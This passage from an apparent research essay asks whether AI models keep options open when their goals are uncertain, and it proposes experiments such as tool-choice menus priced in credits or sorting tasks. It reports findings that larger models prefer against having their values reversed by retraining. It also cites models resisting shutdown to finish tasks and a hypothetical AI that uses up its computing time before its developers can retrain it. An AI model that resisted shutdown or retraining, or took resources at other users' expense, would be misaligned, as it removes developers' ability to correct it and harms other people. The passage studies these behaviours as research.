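None of these tests can show that uncertain goals produce option-seeking. A model that resists shutdown to finish a task is like the driver who wants both cars. She has one goal and is unsure only about the weather. We would learn more by putting the same model in the same situation before giving it a task. If it protected itself just as much, the task would not explain this, but a general habit of self-protection still might.

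### Models that developers may retrain

A model may have evidence that its developers will retrain it but not know what values it will have afterwards. Whether this uncertainty gives it a reason to keep its options open depends on how much it endorses the new values. Existing evidence suggests that larger models endorse them less.

Mazeika and colleagues took pairs of outcomes that a model ranked clearly and described a future in which it would rank them in the opposite order. They called a reversal more severe when the model's utilities for the two outcomes were further apart. Larger models had a stronger preference against severe reversals. A model that acted on such a preference would have a reason to leave its successor fewer options, like the AI that used up its computing time before its developers could retrain it.

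However, these were answers to hypothetical questions, and Mazeika and colleagues say they don't show current models actively resisting changes to their values. The answers may also vary with context. When Trhlik and colleagues asked about outcomes for the model itself, such as preventing its own shutdown or a change to its values, three of their five models ranked the outcomes in the same order in every context, but for Mistral Small 4, the correlation between its answers in the two most different contexts was 0.40.

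We also can't settle the question of endorsement by giving the model a single goal over pairs of an outcome and a set of values. Carroll and colleagues make this point about people whose preferences change. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function the person might come to have. Including the person's state of mind in the description doesn't remove the ambiguity, because someone still has to decide whose judgement counts. Similarly, if a model expects retraining, spending its resources now may be best by its present values, while saving them may be best by its later ones.

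### Choosing the menu before learning the goal

The most direct test would have a model choose a menu of options before it learned its objective, and require it to give something up for a longer menu. A limited search found no such test, though one may exist. Some recent experiments come close. In one version of *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a model choosing an apartment can pick one or ask a resident which of two they prefer. But the unknown preference is the resident's, and only one answer is correct, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the model would give up to wait. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), models choose which potions to learn to make, and most of them favor simpler recipes than people do. These models set their own goals and don't have to prepare for an unknown one.

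A simple version would involve two jobs, coding and translation, that each need a different tool. An agent earns 100 credits if it has the right tool and nothing if it doesn't. Before it learns which job it will get, it can take one tool for free or pay extra to take both.

| What the agent knows when it chooses its tools | Most it should pay for the second tool |
|---|---|
| The job is coding | 0 |
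| 90% chance of coding, 10% of translation | 10 |
| 70% chance of coding, 30% of translation | 30 |
| Equal chances | 50 |
| Equal chances, but it must commit to one tool before it learns the job | 0 |

The researchers would offer the second tool at a range of prices, including zero. They would learn little from an agent accepting it for free, since even an agent that knows its job can do so. If an agent paid about 20 regardless of the odds, even when it already knew the job, it would have a habit of keeping options open, like the players who kept clicking on doors they had no use for. If the amount it paid rose with the odds as in the table, it would be valuing the option according to the formula.

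But credits give the agent a fixed goal, so this version tests only uncertainty about facts. To test uncertainty about goals, the later message should set the objective itself, such as making a report as short or as thorough as possible, and keeping options open should require something other than credits. Wang and colleagues found that models choose the shorter version of a task more often when it is tedious, such as sorting words, than when it is creative, such as writing metaphors. The agent could therefore have to do extra sorting to keep its options open.

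The researchers would first have to measure how many lists the agent would sort to get the right tool when it knew its objective. Suppose it would sort 40 lists for a tool that helps it write a thorough report. If there were only a 10 percent chance that the user would want thoroughness, it should sort up to 4 lists to have the tool ready, assuming that each list is equally unwelcome. If it would sort 40 lists for a known objective and none for a likely one, it would be treating the objective as its own only after the instruction arrived. It would then fail the third condition, however uncertain its goals were.

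The test would need to control carefully for the order of the options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that, after the options swapped places, models never picked the same position when one option was plainly better, but did so 14 percent of the time when the options involved a trade-off and 42 percent when they were about equally good. Prices near the formula's figure make the two choices about equally good, so position would have the most influence there. The researchers should show every pair in both orders and repeat the test in several contexts. They should also set the choice inside ordinary work, such as preparing a workspace before a client's brief arrives, because a model that recognized a textbook problem might calculate the textbook answer.

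Researchers could then test whether the agent takes options at other people's expense. Suppose the second tool is free for the agent but comes from another user, who loses 30 credits without it. If the agent takes the tool when it has a 50 percent chance of needing it but leaves it when the chance is 10 percent, it gives the other user's loss between a third and five thirds of the weight it gives its own. If it takes the tool even at 10 percent, the weight is below a third. If it still takes the tool when it knows that the job is coding, uncertainty about its goal can't be the reason.
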